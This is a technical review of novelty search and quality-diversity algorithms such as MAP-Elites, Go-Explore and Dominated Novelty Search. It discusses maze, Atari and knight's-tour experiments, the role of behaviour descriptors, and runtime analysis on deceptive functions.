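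Novelty with global performance produced the creatures that travelled farthest. Local competition produced creatures that travelled no farther than those evolved for performance alone, but it covered the range of body types as well as novelty alone did and came closest to the best performance for each type. A typical run with local competition ended with worm-like crawlers, one-legged hoppers and four-legged walkers in the same population, whereas the two set-ups with global competition usually converged on one body plan.

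On this evidence, someone who needs one fast robot should therefore prefer the global version. The population size is fixed, so improving tall, light creatures leaves less of the population for the body types that move best. Lehman and Stanley argue that a variety of well-adapted creatures is more interesting than a single champion, though they concede that interest is subjective.

Searching for novelty alone did worst on distance. It filled the population with varied bodies, but in typical runs none of them could move properly. A creature could be new just by being taller, whereas the robot in the earlier walking experiment had to stay upright to get anywhere new. The search therefore needed a performance score to favour creatures that moved.

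### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, wanted the same kind of result from a simpler algorithm. MAP-Elites divides behaviour space into fixed cells and keeps one solution in each:

1. The user chooses a performance score and a descriptor, and divides each dimension of the descriptor into intervals. With height and weight as the descriptor, one cell might be for tall, light robots.
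2. The program generates some random solutions, runs them, and puts each in the cell that matches its descriptor. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps the best.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random, with equal probability, and makes a changed copy of the elite there. (It can also cross two elites.)
4. It runs the new solution and records its descriptor and performance.
5. If the matching cell is empty or holds a worse solution, the new one moves in. Otherwise the program discards it.
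6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has used up its budget, and returns the whole map.

Goldberg's three-bit function shows how a low scorer can survive. Suppose that the descriptor is the number of ones in the string, which gives four cells, and that each change flips one bit. One possible lineage is:

| Parent | New string | Score | Cell | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| – | 100 | 14 | One 1 | Fills an empty cell |
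| 100 | 000 | 28 | No 1s | Fills an empty cell |
| 000 | 001 | 26 | One 1 | Replaces 100 |
| 001 | 011 | 0 | Two 1s | Fills an empty cell |
| 011 | 111 | 30 | Three 1s | Fills an empty cell |

A hill climber that starts from 100 stops at 000. MAP-Elites keeps 011, despite its score of 0, because its cell was empty. With three cells occupied, 011 then has a one-in-three chance of being the next parent, the same chance as the string that scores 28.

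This can fail with a different descriptor, because stepping stones are protected only from better solutions in other cells. If the descriptor is just the first bit, there are two cells, and a search that starts from 100 gets stuck once it has found 000. The strings 101 and 110 belong in the same cell as 100, which scores 14, so the program discards both and cannot reach 111 by changing one bit at a time.

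The route can also be much longer than four changes. In Yang's problem, which joins ten copies of the function, a string of zeros with 011 in one copy scores 252. It has two ones, so it shares a cell with strings that have 001 in two copies, which score 276 and will displace it. A copy with two ones is not certain to survive until the cell for eleven ones, where at least one of the ten copies must have two or more. To get there from all zeros, a lineage may have to add a one to every copy, which lowers the score from 280 to 260, and then one more, which lowers it to 234. The next change can complete a 111, and removing the spare ones then raises the score to 282.

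Mouret and Clune observed long detours of this kind in an experiment with neural networks that had to detect whether there was an object on both the left and the right of an eight-pixel "retina". The descriptor was the total cost of the network's connections and its modularity, roughly how far it divides into separate parts. Most elites had parents from nearby cells, but the full lineages of four randomly chosen elites often passed through many regions of the map.

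Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling, running each 20 times with the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites was significantly better on all four of their measures, which included the number of cells filled and the average performance across the map. It also found the best single network, even though the ordinary algorithm selected only for performance. They attributed this to deception in the retina problem.

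Mouret and Clune called these results preliminary and planned to redo every experiment. They also could not explain why novelty search with local competition filled fewer cells than random sampling. It may have been run with poor settings.

MAP-Elites has practical advantages over its predecessor. Novelty search has to find each solution's nearest neighbours, while MAP-Elites only looks up one cell. The MAP-Elites archive is also its population, so there is no separate population that could leave a region and later rediscover it.

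Rewarding both novelty and performance requires a large number of evaluations. The map of about 15,000 gaits that helped a damaged six-legged robot to walk again took a few million simulated trials to fill. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, tried to reduce the number of evaluations by using the fact that elites tend to lie in a small part of the parameter space, even though they behave very differently. Mouret explains in a later review that this makes crossover unusually effective, because two elites are likely to have many parameters in common.

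### Larger networks, and a weight that adapts

The early experiments used networks with at most a few hundred connections. In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) tried the idea on much larger networks, including a humanoid controller with about 167,000 parameters. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, so reward serves as the objective function.

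Their starting point was evolution strategies, a method that moves a whole network in small steps instead of breeding from pairs of parents. At each step, the program makes n copies of the network's parameters θ, adds a random change εᵢ to each copy, and runs them all. It then moves θ towards the changes that worked well:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ [w · f(θᵢ) + (1 − w) · N(θᵢ)] · εᵢ

Here f is the reward, N is the novelty score, α is the step size and σ is the size of the random changes. The program converts reward and novelty to ranks to make them comparable. Setting the weight w to 1 gives ordinary evolution strategies, 0 gives pure novelty search, and 0.5 gives an equal mix (NSR-ES). In the adaptive version (NSRA-ES), w starts at 1, so the search initially follows only the reward. Whenever 50 generations pass without a new best reward, w falls by 0.05, which shifts weight toward novelty.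 Each time a new best appears, w rises by 0.05.

The first test was a simulated humanoid learning to walk, with its final position as the descriptor. On open ground the task wasn't deceptive. Conti and colleagues then put a three-sided enclosure in front of the starting point and rewarded only distance in that direction, so that walking straight ahead led into the trap. They also tested the methods on 12 Atari video games. The table gives both humanoid results and eight of the games, as medians over ten runs for the humanoid and five for each game:

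| Task | Reward only | Novelty only | Equal mix | Adaptive mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid, open ground | 8,098.5 | 6,010.5 | 6,756.9 | 7,923.1 |
| Humanoid, trap | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| Frostbite | 367.4 | 250.0 | 2,978.6 | 3,785.4 |
| Seaquest | 960.0 | 1,044.5 | 2,329.7 | 960.0 |
| Q*bert | 1,075.0 | 1,234.1 | 1,400.0 | 1,350.0 |
| Beam Rider | 871.7 | 805.5 | 876.9 | 906.4 |
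| Freeway | 31.1 | 22.8 | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| Alien | 3,283.8 | 1,124.5 | 2,186.2 | 4,846.4 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885.0 | 1,761.9 | 6,723.3 | 7,303.3 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the trap in place, reward-only search got stuck in every run. Novelty alone avoided the trap but made slow progress, and both mixtures did better. On open ground, novelty alone and the equal mix performed worse than reward alone, while the adaptive mix did about as well.

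The Atari results follow a similar pattern. Conti and colleagues had seen reward-only search stall early in five of the 12 games (Frostbite, Seaquest, Q*bert, Beam Rider and Freeway). The equal mix of reward and novelty beat it in all five, though only slightly in Beam Rider and Freeway, and was worse or no different in the other seven. The adaptive mix beat reward-only search in eight games. Novelty alone beat it in two and did worse in nine. Frostbite is the best evidence for combining reward and novelty, because each did poorly alone and the mixtures scored about eight to ten times as much as reward alone.

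Seaquest has an unusually clear local optimum. The player controls a submarine that must surface for air, which means giving up reward for a while. Reward-only search learned to dive to the bottom, shoot fish and never come up. Novelty alone learned to surface in all five runs but didn't shoot very well. The equal mix learned to do both. The adaptive mix got stuck in the same local optimum as reward-only search, because w changed too slowly for a run of 200 generations. When Conti and colleagues let w change every 10 generations, it matched the equal mix.

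The comparison favours novelty in two ways. Conti and colleagues deliberately chose many games in which reward-only search had stalled, so the Atari results don't show how common such games are. The novelty methods also kept several networks (five for the humanoid, three for Atari) and gave more updates to the more novel ones, while reward-only search had a single network. Conti and colleagues thought that both the novelty score and the extra networks helped, and left separating the two effects to later work. *Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this research to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

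### Go-Explore

None of these methods scored any points on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player has to perform precise sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards. *Go-Explore* (2019) made progress on it with an approach much like that of MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites stores controllers according to what they do over a whole trial, whereas Go-Explore stores situations it has reached in the game, along with a way of getting back to each. It repeatedly picks a stored situation, returns to it and explores from there, so it can build on a promising position even if reaching it earned no reward. A network then learns to play using the best routes as demonstrations.

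The best earlier algorithms of this kind averaged about 11,500 points. Go-Explore averaged 43,763 without special knowledge of the game, and 666,474 when the researchers supplied some. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), beat the human world record of 1.2 million. Its developers first had to fix a software bug that recorded a loss of a million points when the score counter overflowed at a million.

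### When the descriptor does not line up with performance

The toy example with the first bit showed that a poor descriptor can make MAP-Elites discard the stepping stones it needs. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) studied this problem in mazes in *Quality Diversity*. They call a descriptor "aligned" with performance to the degree that finding new behaviours also tends to lead to better ones. With an aligned descriptor, solutions with the same behaviour typically have similar scores, and so do the best solutions in neighbouring regions of behaviour space.

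A maze robot's final position is highly aligned with the objective of reaching the goal, since a search that keeps finding new places for the robot to stop will eventually find the goal. For contrast, Pugh and colleagues divided each trial into five equal periods and recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible behaviours, and a search could find them all without reaching the goal.

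This could trap MAP-Elites. Suppose two robots each face north, north, east, east and north in turn. One ends up in a dead end beside the goal, and the other is on the right path but still far away. They belong in the same cell, and the first has the better score, so MAP-Elites keeps it and discards the second, which was the stepping stone. If the descriptor were final position, the robots would be in different cells and MAP-Elites would keep both.

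When the descriptor is the robot's final position, however, the performance score barely distinguishes the robots in a cell, because they all stopped in nearly the same place and so are nearly the same distance from the goal. Keeping only the best robot in each cell matters when the descriptor leaves out something that affects performance, but in that case MAP-Elites can also discard a useful stepping stone.

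Pugh and colleagues note that most published applications use unaligned descriptors, because the variety that people want usually has little to do with performance. Someone who wants walking robots with different numbers of legs, for example, has no reason to think that more legs will make a robot walk better. In an earlier, fairly easy maze, unaligned descriptors often slowed the search for acceptable solutions. In their 2016 study, Pugh and colleagues used much larger mazes with several traps in a row, and concluded that on sufficiently deceptive problems the wrong descriptor can prevent the search from finding the best solutions at all.

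Their main remedy is to use two descriptors. In the MAP-Elites version, the program keeps one map for headings and another for final positions, picks equal numbers of parents from each, and offers every new solution to both. The second map preserves stepping stones that the first would discard, and the first still gives the user the intended variety of headings. They report that searching with several descriptors overcame some of the difficulties. A more modest variant keeps a second solution in each cell and gives weaker new solutions a 30% chance of taking that place.

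The Atari experiments suggest that a reward signal can partly compensate for a crude descriptor. Conti and colleagues used the contents of the game console's memory at every time step, rather than a descriptor designed for the purpose. Novelty measured this way was a poor guide by itself in most of the games but was often useful when combined with reward.

### Distance to fitter neighbours

MAP-Elites also needs the user to set the boundaries of behaviour space in advance, and it reserves cells for behaviours that may be impossible. This gets worse as descriptors become more detailed. A descriptor that records a robot's position at 30 points along its path has 60 dimensions, and splitting each in two would give more than a billion billion cells. Most would be impossible to fill, because a robot can't cross the maze between one point and the next.

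Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, do away with the cells. Their algorithm keeps a population of fixed size and scores each solution x by its distance to solutions that outperform it:

s(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, φ₁) + … + dist(x, φₖ)]

where φⱼ is the j-th nearest solution in behaviour space with a better performance score than x. The best performer has no fitter neighbours, so it gets an infinite score and always survives. Any other solution can raise its score by overtaking a nearby rival, which removes that rival from the calculation, or by moving away from the solutions that beat it.

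The only change to the novelty score is that worse solutions no longer count as neighbours. For example, a population for Goldberg's function might contain 000, 001, 010 and 011, with the number of ones as the descriptor and k = 1. The string 000 performs best, so it gets an infinite score. The nearest fitter string to 001 is 000, at a distance of 1. The nearest fitter string to 010 is 001, at a distance of 0 because both contain a single one. The nearest fitter strings to 011 are 001 and 010, both at a distance of 1. If there is room for only three strings, the program drops 010, which has a performance of 22, and keeps the stepping stone 011, which has a performance of 0.

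Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared the method with MAP-Elites and two other quality-diversity algorithms, running each experiment ten times. They measured how much of behaviour space each final population covered and the total performance across the covered regions. Both measures assess the collection as a whole, so they don't show whether the method finds a better single solution or reaches a goal sooner.

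The method significantly outperformed MAP-Elites (p < 0.001) on a two-legged walker and on a four-legged robot among obstacles, two tasks where no solution can reach some regions of behaviour space. The two methods performed about equally on the same four-legged robot without obstacles, where a grid fits the space well. This pattern supports the explanation that MAP-Elites performs worse when it reserves cells it can't fill. The results appear as curves and significance tests without percentage gains, so it is clearer which method did better than by how much.

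The same team also used a version of Lehman and Stanley's maze and described each robot by its position at several points along its path. The new method beat MAP-Elites at every number of points they tested. It also beat the other two algorithms in most cases, though its lead over them was not significant with 2 or 10 points. The method needs no predefined bounds, but someone still has to choose the parameter k, although the abstract says that no predefined parameters are needed.

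In a final experiment, a neural network learned to compress each robot's path into a few numbers, which the search used as the descriptor. The behaviour space then changes during the search and has no fixed boundaries, so an ordinary MAP-Elites grid cannot be used. Dominated Novelty Search outperformed the remaining two algorithms on both measures.

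## The case that novelty search only covers a space its designer chose

Dominated Novelty Search needs no grid, but like every other method built on novelty search, it still compares solutions through a behaviour descriptor. A sceptic can argue that the choice of descriptor explains most of these methods' success. In the maze experiments, the descriptor was the robot's final position, so the goal was one of the places that the search would fill. On this view, reaching the goal without measuring the distance to it is not very impressive, because the designer picked a space in which the search could easily reach the goal by spreading out.

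Researchers who work on novelty search largely accept that the designer chooses the space it covers. *Agent Spaces* (2021) notes that the behaviour function relies on human input, so the exploration, the diversity and the final reward all depend on what the practitioner believes about the problem. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) describes the behaviour space as hand-designed and says that fitting it to a problem requires prior knowledge of the task. Lehman and Stanley themselves write that the novelty measure, like a fitness function, must suit the domain.

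A rough calculation shows how much the descriptor simplifies the search. Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, give the size of the hard maze as 200 by 200 units. The target has a five-unit radius, so it covers about one five-hundredth of the floor, and robots scattered evenly over the floor would be expected to hit it in about 500 tries.

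The program can't scatter robots evenly across the maze, because it controls only their neural networks, and most networks drive the robot into a nearby wall. Novelty search took about 35,000 evaluations on average to solve the hard maze, 70 times as many as even scattering would need. So the descriptor makes the goal easy to hit, but most of the search goes into producing robots that can reach the far parts of the maze at all.

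### Uniform sampling of behaviour space

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, turned the sceptic's view into a model. They assert that novelty search behaves, in the long run, like uniform random search in behaviour space, meaning that regions of equal size are equally likely to receive the next solution. Because novelty scores change as solutions accumulate, no fixed landscape of peaks and valleys describes the whole run. They checked that the model was consistent with a standard novelty search experiment.

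Sampling behaviours uniformly is very different from sampling parameters uniformly. In the earlier example of 30-bit strings, with the number of ones as the descriptor, about 96% of random strings have between 10 and 20 ones, and the chance of drawing all ones is about one in a billion. A search that sampled the 31 possible behaviours evenly would produce that string about once in 31 tries. Novelty search has this advantage in the model, but no program can get it directly, because a program can choose only the string (or the network) and has to run it to find out the behaviour.

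Now suppose that the algorithm and the descriptor stay the same, but the goal is one particular string with fifteen ones. There are about 155 million strings with fifteen ones, and the descriptor has the same value for all of them. Sampling behaviours evenly would produce one of these strings about once in 31 tries. If the string were picked at random from the 155 million, the chance of hitting the goal on any one try would be about one in 4.8 billion, which is worse than drawing from all possible strings at random.

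A model like this applies only if the reachable behaviour space is bounded, since nothing can spread evenly over an infinite one, and if mutation can get from any region to any other. The search must also run long enough to approach its long-run behaviour, and the model's long-run result gives no estimate of how long that takes. In the maze, this last condition matters most, because the search stops when it first reaches the goal and may never get near an even distribution.

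In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) suggest how the evening-out happens. The mapping from parameters to behaviour is non-linear, so equal steps in the parameters produce unequal steps in behaviour, and new solutions pile up in some regions. They show in simple worked examples that the archive counteracts this bias. They think the usual explanation, that the archive stops the search from backtracking, is incomplete or wrong, because the archive can also make backtracking possible, which is often useful.

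Wiegand's *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* finds a similar tendency in simplified versions of novelty search. The archives in these algorithms converge to an ε-net, a set of points such that everywhere in the space is within a distance ε of some member of the set. This happens because archived solutions are under pressure both to cover the space and to pack efficiently. The result supports the idea of even coverage, but it concerns the archive in a simplified algorithm and does not quite show that each new solution is equally likely to land anywhere.

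### Changing the maze and the descriptor

Lehman and Stanley ran several variants of the hard maze that test the sceptic's view, although they designed them with other questions in mind.

When two of the maze's outer walls were removed, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, as the sceptic would predict. The goal and the inner walls remained, but the goal now took up a much smaller share of the behaviour space. A robot outside the maze could also earn a high novelty score just by setting off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about walls. The objective function succeeded in 2 of 100 runs, which was not significantly different. Opening the maze therefore removed novelty search's advantage without making the objective function more useful.

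In another variant, they used the robot's distance from the goal as the descriptor. Robots at the same distance then count as behaving identically, even if one is in a dead end and another is on the right path. Novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 39 of 40 when the descriptor was final position. This also supports the sceptic, since only the descriptor had changed.

But the same result also contains the best evidence against the sceptic. With this descriptor, novelty search and objective-driven search receive exactly the same number for each robot, so the designer has given novelty search no extra information. Rewarding *new* distances still worked better than rewarding *short* ones. Objective-driven search solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs (4 of 40 in the paper's later comparison), and the difference is significant on a one-tailed test with either figure. With samples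 this small, the effect is modest, but it must come from the pressure towards novelty.

They also made the descriptor coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tested 24 grids, from two to almost 17 million squares a side, with 40 runs each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The four-by-four grid was the slowest, at 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the usual number.

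The sceptic can fairly say that even a coarse map of the floor contains the part of the designer's knowledge that matters, because it keeps nearby places together and distant places apart. But covering the floor evenly can't be the whole explanation. If a program sampled the four squares of the two-by-two grid evenly, a quarter of its robots would end up in the goal's quarter of the maze, and nothing would guide them to the goal from there. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently. Perhaps robots that can cross from one quarter to another have to be fairly good at getting around, and some of them then reach the goal by chance.

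Most surprisingly, making the descriptor longer did not significantly slow the search. Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position at up to 200 moments, which gives a behaviour space of 400 dimensions. Sampling such a space uniformly would be hopeless, so the result refutes any version of the sceptic's view that requires the space to have few dimensions. Lehman and Stanley attribute the result to NEAT's ordering of behaviours from simple to complex. The sceptic can reply that the robot can reach only a tiny part of the space, because its position at one moment largely determines where it can be at the next.

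### Why some descriptors work better than others

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, tested that second answer as part of a study of what makes a descriptor good. They start from the prospects of a solution's descendants. If F(y) is the score of solution y, the probability that x has a descendant with score f after K mutations is

P_K(x, f) = Σ P(x becomes y after K mutations), summed over every y with F(y) = f.

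They call this the descendant fitness probability. A good descriptor gives the same value to solutions with similar prospects, because exploring from both would be redundant, and different values to solutions with different prospects, because otherwise the search may discard a promising solution for resembling a hopeless one. This gives a more precise meaning to "stepping stone", a term they complain Lehman and Stanley never define exactly.

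Their first experiments use a grid of 100 by 100 squares. A solution is a point that starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite corner, and each mutation moves it by up to three squares in each direction. The grid contains no traps, so an objective function would have no trouble with it. Its purpose is to let them change the descriptor and know exactly what they have changed. They ran each version 70 times, with up to two million evaluations per run:

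| Descriptor | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The point's position | 63,440 evaluations on average |
| Position, with the grid folded along the diagonal from start to goal | 27,427 evaluations on average |
| Position, with the grid folded along the other diagonal | Goal found in 6 of 70 runs |
| Position, plus the positions of two irrelevant points | Goal found in 49 of 70 runs |
| Position, plus the positions of three irrelevant points | Goal found in 41 of 70 runs |

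Both folds halve the size of the behaviour space. The first merges mirror-image points, such as (10, 40) and (40, 10), which are equally well placed to reach the goal, and it cuts the search effort by more than half. The second merges the start with the goal, so a point that gets past the middle of the grid appears to be returning to the start and receives a low novelty score. Shrinking the behaviour space therefore helps only if the designer does it in the right way, which requires knowing something about where the goal is.

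The irrelevant points show that extra dimensions can do a lot of harm when they vary independently, but the dimensions in the 400-dimensional maze experiment do not vary independently. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared a robot's final position with a descriptor of eight positions along its route. In the hard maze, the earlier positions correlated strongly with the last one, and the two descriptors performed equally well. In the medium maze, the correlation was lower, and final position alone performed better. This fits the sceptic's answer, although Kistemaker and Whiteson say that their results do not rule out Lehman and Stanley's explanation.

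A third maze, with many narrow corridors, did not fit this pattern. Its correlation was only slightly higher than in the medium maze, yet using final position alone made the search much slower. Many robots took different routes but got stuck in the corridors at nearly identical end points. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that a robot's route, as well as its end point, affected how promising its descendants were. They had not expected this, which illustrates that choosing a descriptor is hard even for researchers who study the problem.

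They conclude that finding a good behaviour function may be as hard as solving the problem itself. They also find it ironic that a method meant to be independent of fitness relies on prior knowledge so closely tied to fitness.

That conclusion is a bit harsh, given a distinction they draw earlier in the same paper. The designer of a descriptor has to know *which* features of behaviour affect success, but not *how* they affect it. In the hard maze, novelty search relies only on the true assumption that where the robot ends up matters. It doesn't need to assume that ending up closer to the goal is better, which is false for much of the route. Novelty search therefore still depends on the designer's knowledge, but on a weaker kind that is more likely to be correct on a deceptive problem.

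### Giving the same information to an objective

If novelty search succeeds mostly because of its designer's knowledge, that knowledge should also help an objective-driven search. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, tried something close to this by splitting the objective function into many smaller ones and choosing parents with lexicase selection. To choose each parent, the program puts the objectives in a new random order. It keeps only the solutions that do best on the first objective, then only those among them that do best on the second, and so on until one is left or the objectives run out.

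One of their test problems is the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit every square of the board exactly once. The score is the number of squares it visits before breaking a rule. This score is deceptive because a tour of 63 squares may look nothing like any tour of 64. Boldi and colleagues divided the board into 4, 16 or 64 blocks and counted the squares visited in each. Suppose one tour visits 50 squares, and another visits only 40 but is the only one to fill the top-left block. Selection on the total would favour the first. Lexicase selection picks the second whenever the top-left block comes first in the order, so the program keeps breeding from it.

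With 16 or 64 objectives, lexicase selection found longer knight's tours than MAP-Elites, which used the knight's final square as its descriptor. In another test, robots in a version of Lehman and Stanley's maze were rewarded for progress towards the goal, with a separate total for each region of the floor. Lexicase selection outperformed MAP-Elites here too, finding the best solution faster. On problems that were not deceptive, where the aim was to fill a map with good solutions, MAP-Elites generally explored better.

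These results count against the stronger claims for novelty, because a search can escape deception without a novelty score if it doesn't add everything it measures into one number. The results don't show that lexicase selection beats novelty search, since Boldi and colleagues compared lexicase selection only with MAP-Elites and ran each method only ten times.

These results also fit the sceptic's view quite well, because both methods used information about location, MAP-Elites in its descriptor and lexicase selection in how it divided the objective. But Boldi and colleagues also propose dividing the reward by time instead, and they report that the method is robust to how the reward is divided. If so, part of the benefit must come from keeping solutions that are good at different parts of a task, and not only from information about location.

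### Does the search leave any skill behind?

Lehman and Stanley have always said that a finished run of novelty search leaves behind more than a record of the space it covered. A robot that keeps having to reach new places must learn to avoid walls and go through doorways, and these skills should be useful elsewhere. If novelty search only covers a space, though, a run should leave little beyond that record.

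Velez and Clune tested this claim in reply to critics who described novelty search as random or exhaustive search. They cite *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011), by Cuccu and Gomez, for doubts about whether the method scales to harder problems. A common worry was that the search would get lost in a vast space.

Researchers ran novelty search in the hard maze 50 times and took the first robot to solve it in each run. They then put these robots in a new maze, 450 units square, laid out so that a memorised route from the old maze would run straight into walls. Without further evolution, the robots covered significantly more of the new maze than robots with random networks. They also beat random networks with the same number of neurons, so network size alone did not explain the difference.

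Next, they used each robot to seed a new novelty search, with the goal in one of 14 places. The searches that started from experienced robots reached the goal sooner than those that started from random ones in all 14 cases, and the difference was significant in 10. In three of the other four, the goal was in the farthest parts of the maze, where the search took so long that the random networks had time to catch up.

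The robots did carry over some skill, but it is less clear whether they owed it to novelty. Velez and Clune also tested 50 robots evolved with an ordinary objective function, and found almost no significant differences between them and the novelty-evolved robots. They had needed 306 runs to get those 50, because the objective function usually failed in the hard maze. All the robots in both groups had solved that maze, and any robot that can do so is probably good at avoiding walls. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that robots evolved by novelty search gain no reusable skills, but it doesn't show that they gain more than robots evolved by other methods.

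When novelty search resumed in the new maze, the experienced robots at first travelled less far than before. Velez and Clune explain that no robot had yet explored the area around the start, so stopping there was new, and the search temporarily favoured robots that had lost the ability to travel far. This counts against the idea that skills simply accumulate, because novelty search preserves a skill only as long as the skill leads somewhere new.

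*How Evolvable is Novelty Search?* (Shorten and Nitschke, 2014) reports a less favourable result. Shorten and Nitschke evolved populations in fairly easy mazes, using either novelty or an objective function, then moved them to more complex mazes and continued with either method. The populations that had first evolved under the objective function did better in the second maze than those that had evolved under novelty.

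The difference in design may explain the disagreement. Velez and Clune made each new population by copying a single successful robot from each run, while Shorten and Nitschke transferred the whole population. After a novelty search, a population is spread across everything the robots can do, including stopping in useless places, whereas a population evolved for an objective has more robots that are good at heading for the goal. The first mazes were also easy, so following the objective function mostly led toward the goal. Neither study shows what would happen to whole populations after a hard first maze, where objective-driven search would usually have no solution to transfer.

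*On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (Gašperov and Đurasević, 2023) defines evolvability as a solution's ability to produce offspring that behave differently from one another. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux and colleagues, 2020) finds that novelty search favours such solutions even in a bounded behaviour space. In an unbounded space, they have an advantage because their offspring are more likely to land in empty regions. A bounded space eventually fills up, which could remove that advantage, but the novelty scores keep changing and continue to reward solutions whose descendants move around a lot in behaviour space.

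This is consistent with Shorten and Nitschke, because a network can have very varied offspring, none of which is good at a new maze. But it does mean that "only covers a space" is too dismissive. Novelty search breeds networks that are increasingly good at producing new behaviour, whereas a search that sampled behaviours evenly and independently would have no lineages to improve. The sceptic can still reply that the descriptor defines what counts as new, so the designer has also chosen what kind of variety these networks are good at producing.

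### Searches that can plan

Another objection is that little follows from the maze results, even if they are all correct, because the case against objectives concerns searches that cannot plan. A person looking at the hard maze from above would see that the way out begins by leading away from the exit, and would take it while still having the exit as their objective. They avoid the dead end because they can work out what a move leads to, while the evolutionary algorithm scores each robot only by where it is now. On this view, the mazes show that it is a mistake to select greedily on a poor measure of progress, and there is nothing wrong with having a goal.

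Velez and Clune's own experiment, for example, used an algorithm that aims at a target throughout and isn't trapped by dead ends. To measure how far their robots had got, they used A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, to find the shortest path through the maze from the start to each end point.

The natural reply is that A* is given a map. Lehman and Stanley stress that their task is not pathfinding, because the search has to find a network that can steer through the maze by itself. Nobody has a map that shows which connection strengths produce which behaviour, and the only way to find out is to run the network. They add that the program has no advance information about how to reach an empty region of behaviour space, just as it has none about how to reach the goal.

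In *Selection-Expansion*, Chenu, Perrin and colleagues (2021) compared diversity algorithms with motion planners, which find a path for a robot by extending outwards from positions it can already reach. They found that the two explore in much the same way if similar networks lead to similar outcomes. When a small change to a network can produce a completely different outcome, diversity algorithms no longer explore like motion planners, and their performance depends heavily on details such as which solutions they discard.

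The reply works for robot controllers, where planning over connection strengths is impossible. It is a much weaker defense of the advice to abandon one's highest goals, because people pursuing an ambitious goal usually know at least some of the steps that lead to it. For example, someone who knows how a Chinese finger trap works immediately pushes both fingers in to get them out.

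## When does rewarding novelty beat pursuing the goal?

For searches that can't plan, we can sometimes calculate how long each kind takes, at least on very simple problems. A standard example is Trap, a function on strings of n bits. A string's score is its number of ones, except that the all-zeros string scores n + 1. With ten bits, the all-ones string scores 10 and the all-zeros string scores 11. The score therefore generally rewards moving away from the best string.

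### Ten billion evaluations or a few hundred

The usual objective-driven algorithm in this kind of analysis is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. It keeps one string, makes a copy, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. Unlike the hill climber described earlier, which changed exactly one bit at a time, it can make any change in a single step, so it always finds the best string eventually.

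On Trap, the algorithm nearly always climbs to all ones first. Only the all-zeros string is better, so it then has to flip all n bits in one step. The chance of that is (1/n)ⁿ, so the average wait is nⁿ evaluations, or ten billion for ten bits. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) credits Droste, Jansen and Wegener with the general result that the expected time never exceeds nⁿ on any function. This bound holds because each new copy has at least a one in nⁿ chance of being the best string. Trap is therefore close to the worst case.

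But there are only 1,024 strings of ten bits, so random guessing would find the best one in 1,024 tries on average. The (1+1) algorithm is about ten million times slower. Much of the gap comes from its fixed mutation rate, since a variant that adjusts the rate as it runs solves Trap in time of order 2.34ⁿ log n. This variant is still slower than guessing, but by much less.

Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, analysed a simple version of MAP-Elites with one cell for each possible number of ones. They proved that it fills every cell in expected time of order n² log n, whatever the objective function. For ten bits the argument goes as follows:

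1. The map has 11 cells, so the program picks the elite with the fewest ones at least once in 11 tries on average.
2. If that elite has i ones, the chance of flipping exactly one of them and nothing else is i × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039i.
3. The new string has one fewer one. Its cell is empty, so it goes in regardless of its score.
4. The average wait for this step is therefore at most 11 / 0.039i, or about 284/i evaluations. Adding up the waits for i = 10 down to 1 gives about 830.

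The same argument works in the other direction, towards all ones, so filling the whole map takes at most about 1,660 evaluations on average. Longer strings give these figures:

| Bits | Number of strings | (1+1) algorithm | Map reaches all zeros, at most | Map fills every cell, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10¹⁰ | 830 | 1,660 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 10²⁶ | 4,000 | 8,000 |
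| 30 | about 1 billion | 2 × 10⁴⁴ | 9,900 | 19,900 |

At ten bits the guarantee for the map is only slightly better than guessing. By 30 bits it is about 100,000 times better.

### The descriptor supplies the path

The map succeeds on Trap because its cells form a path from all ones to all zeros, with a single bit flip between neighbouring cells. Choosing the number of ones as the descriptor creates this path. Bossek and Sudholt write that the result for functions like Trap holds only because the descriptor fits the problem, and that swapping the meaning of zeros and ones at some positions would invalidate the proof.

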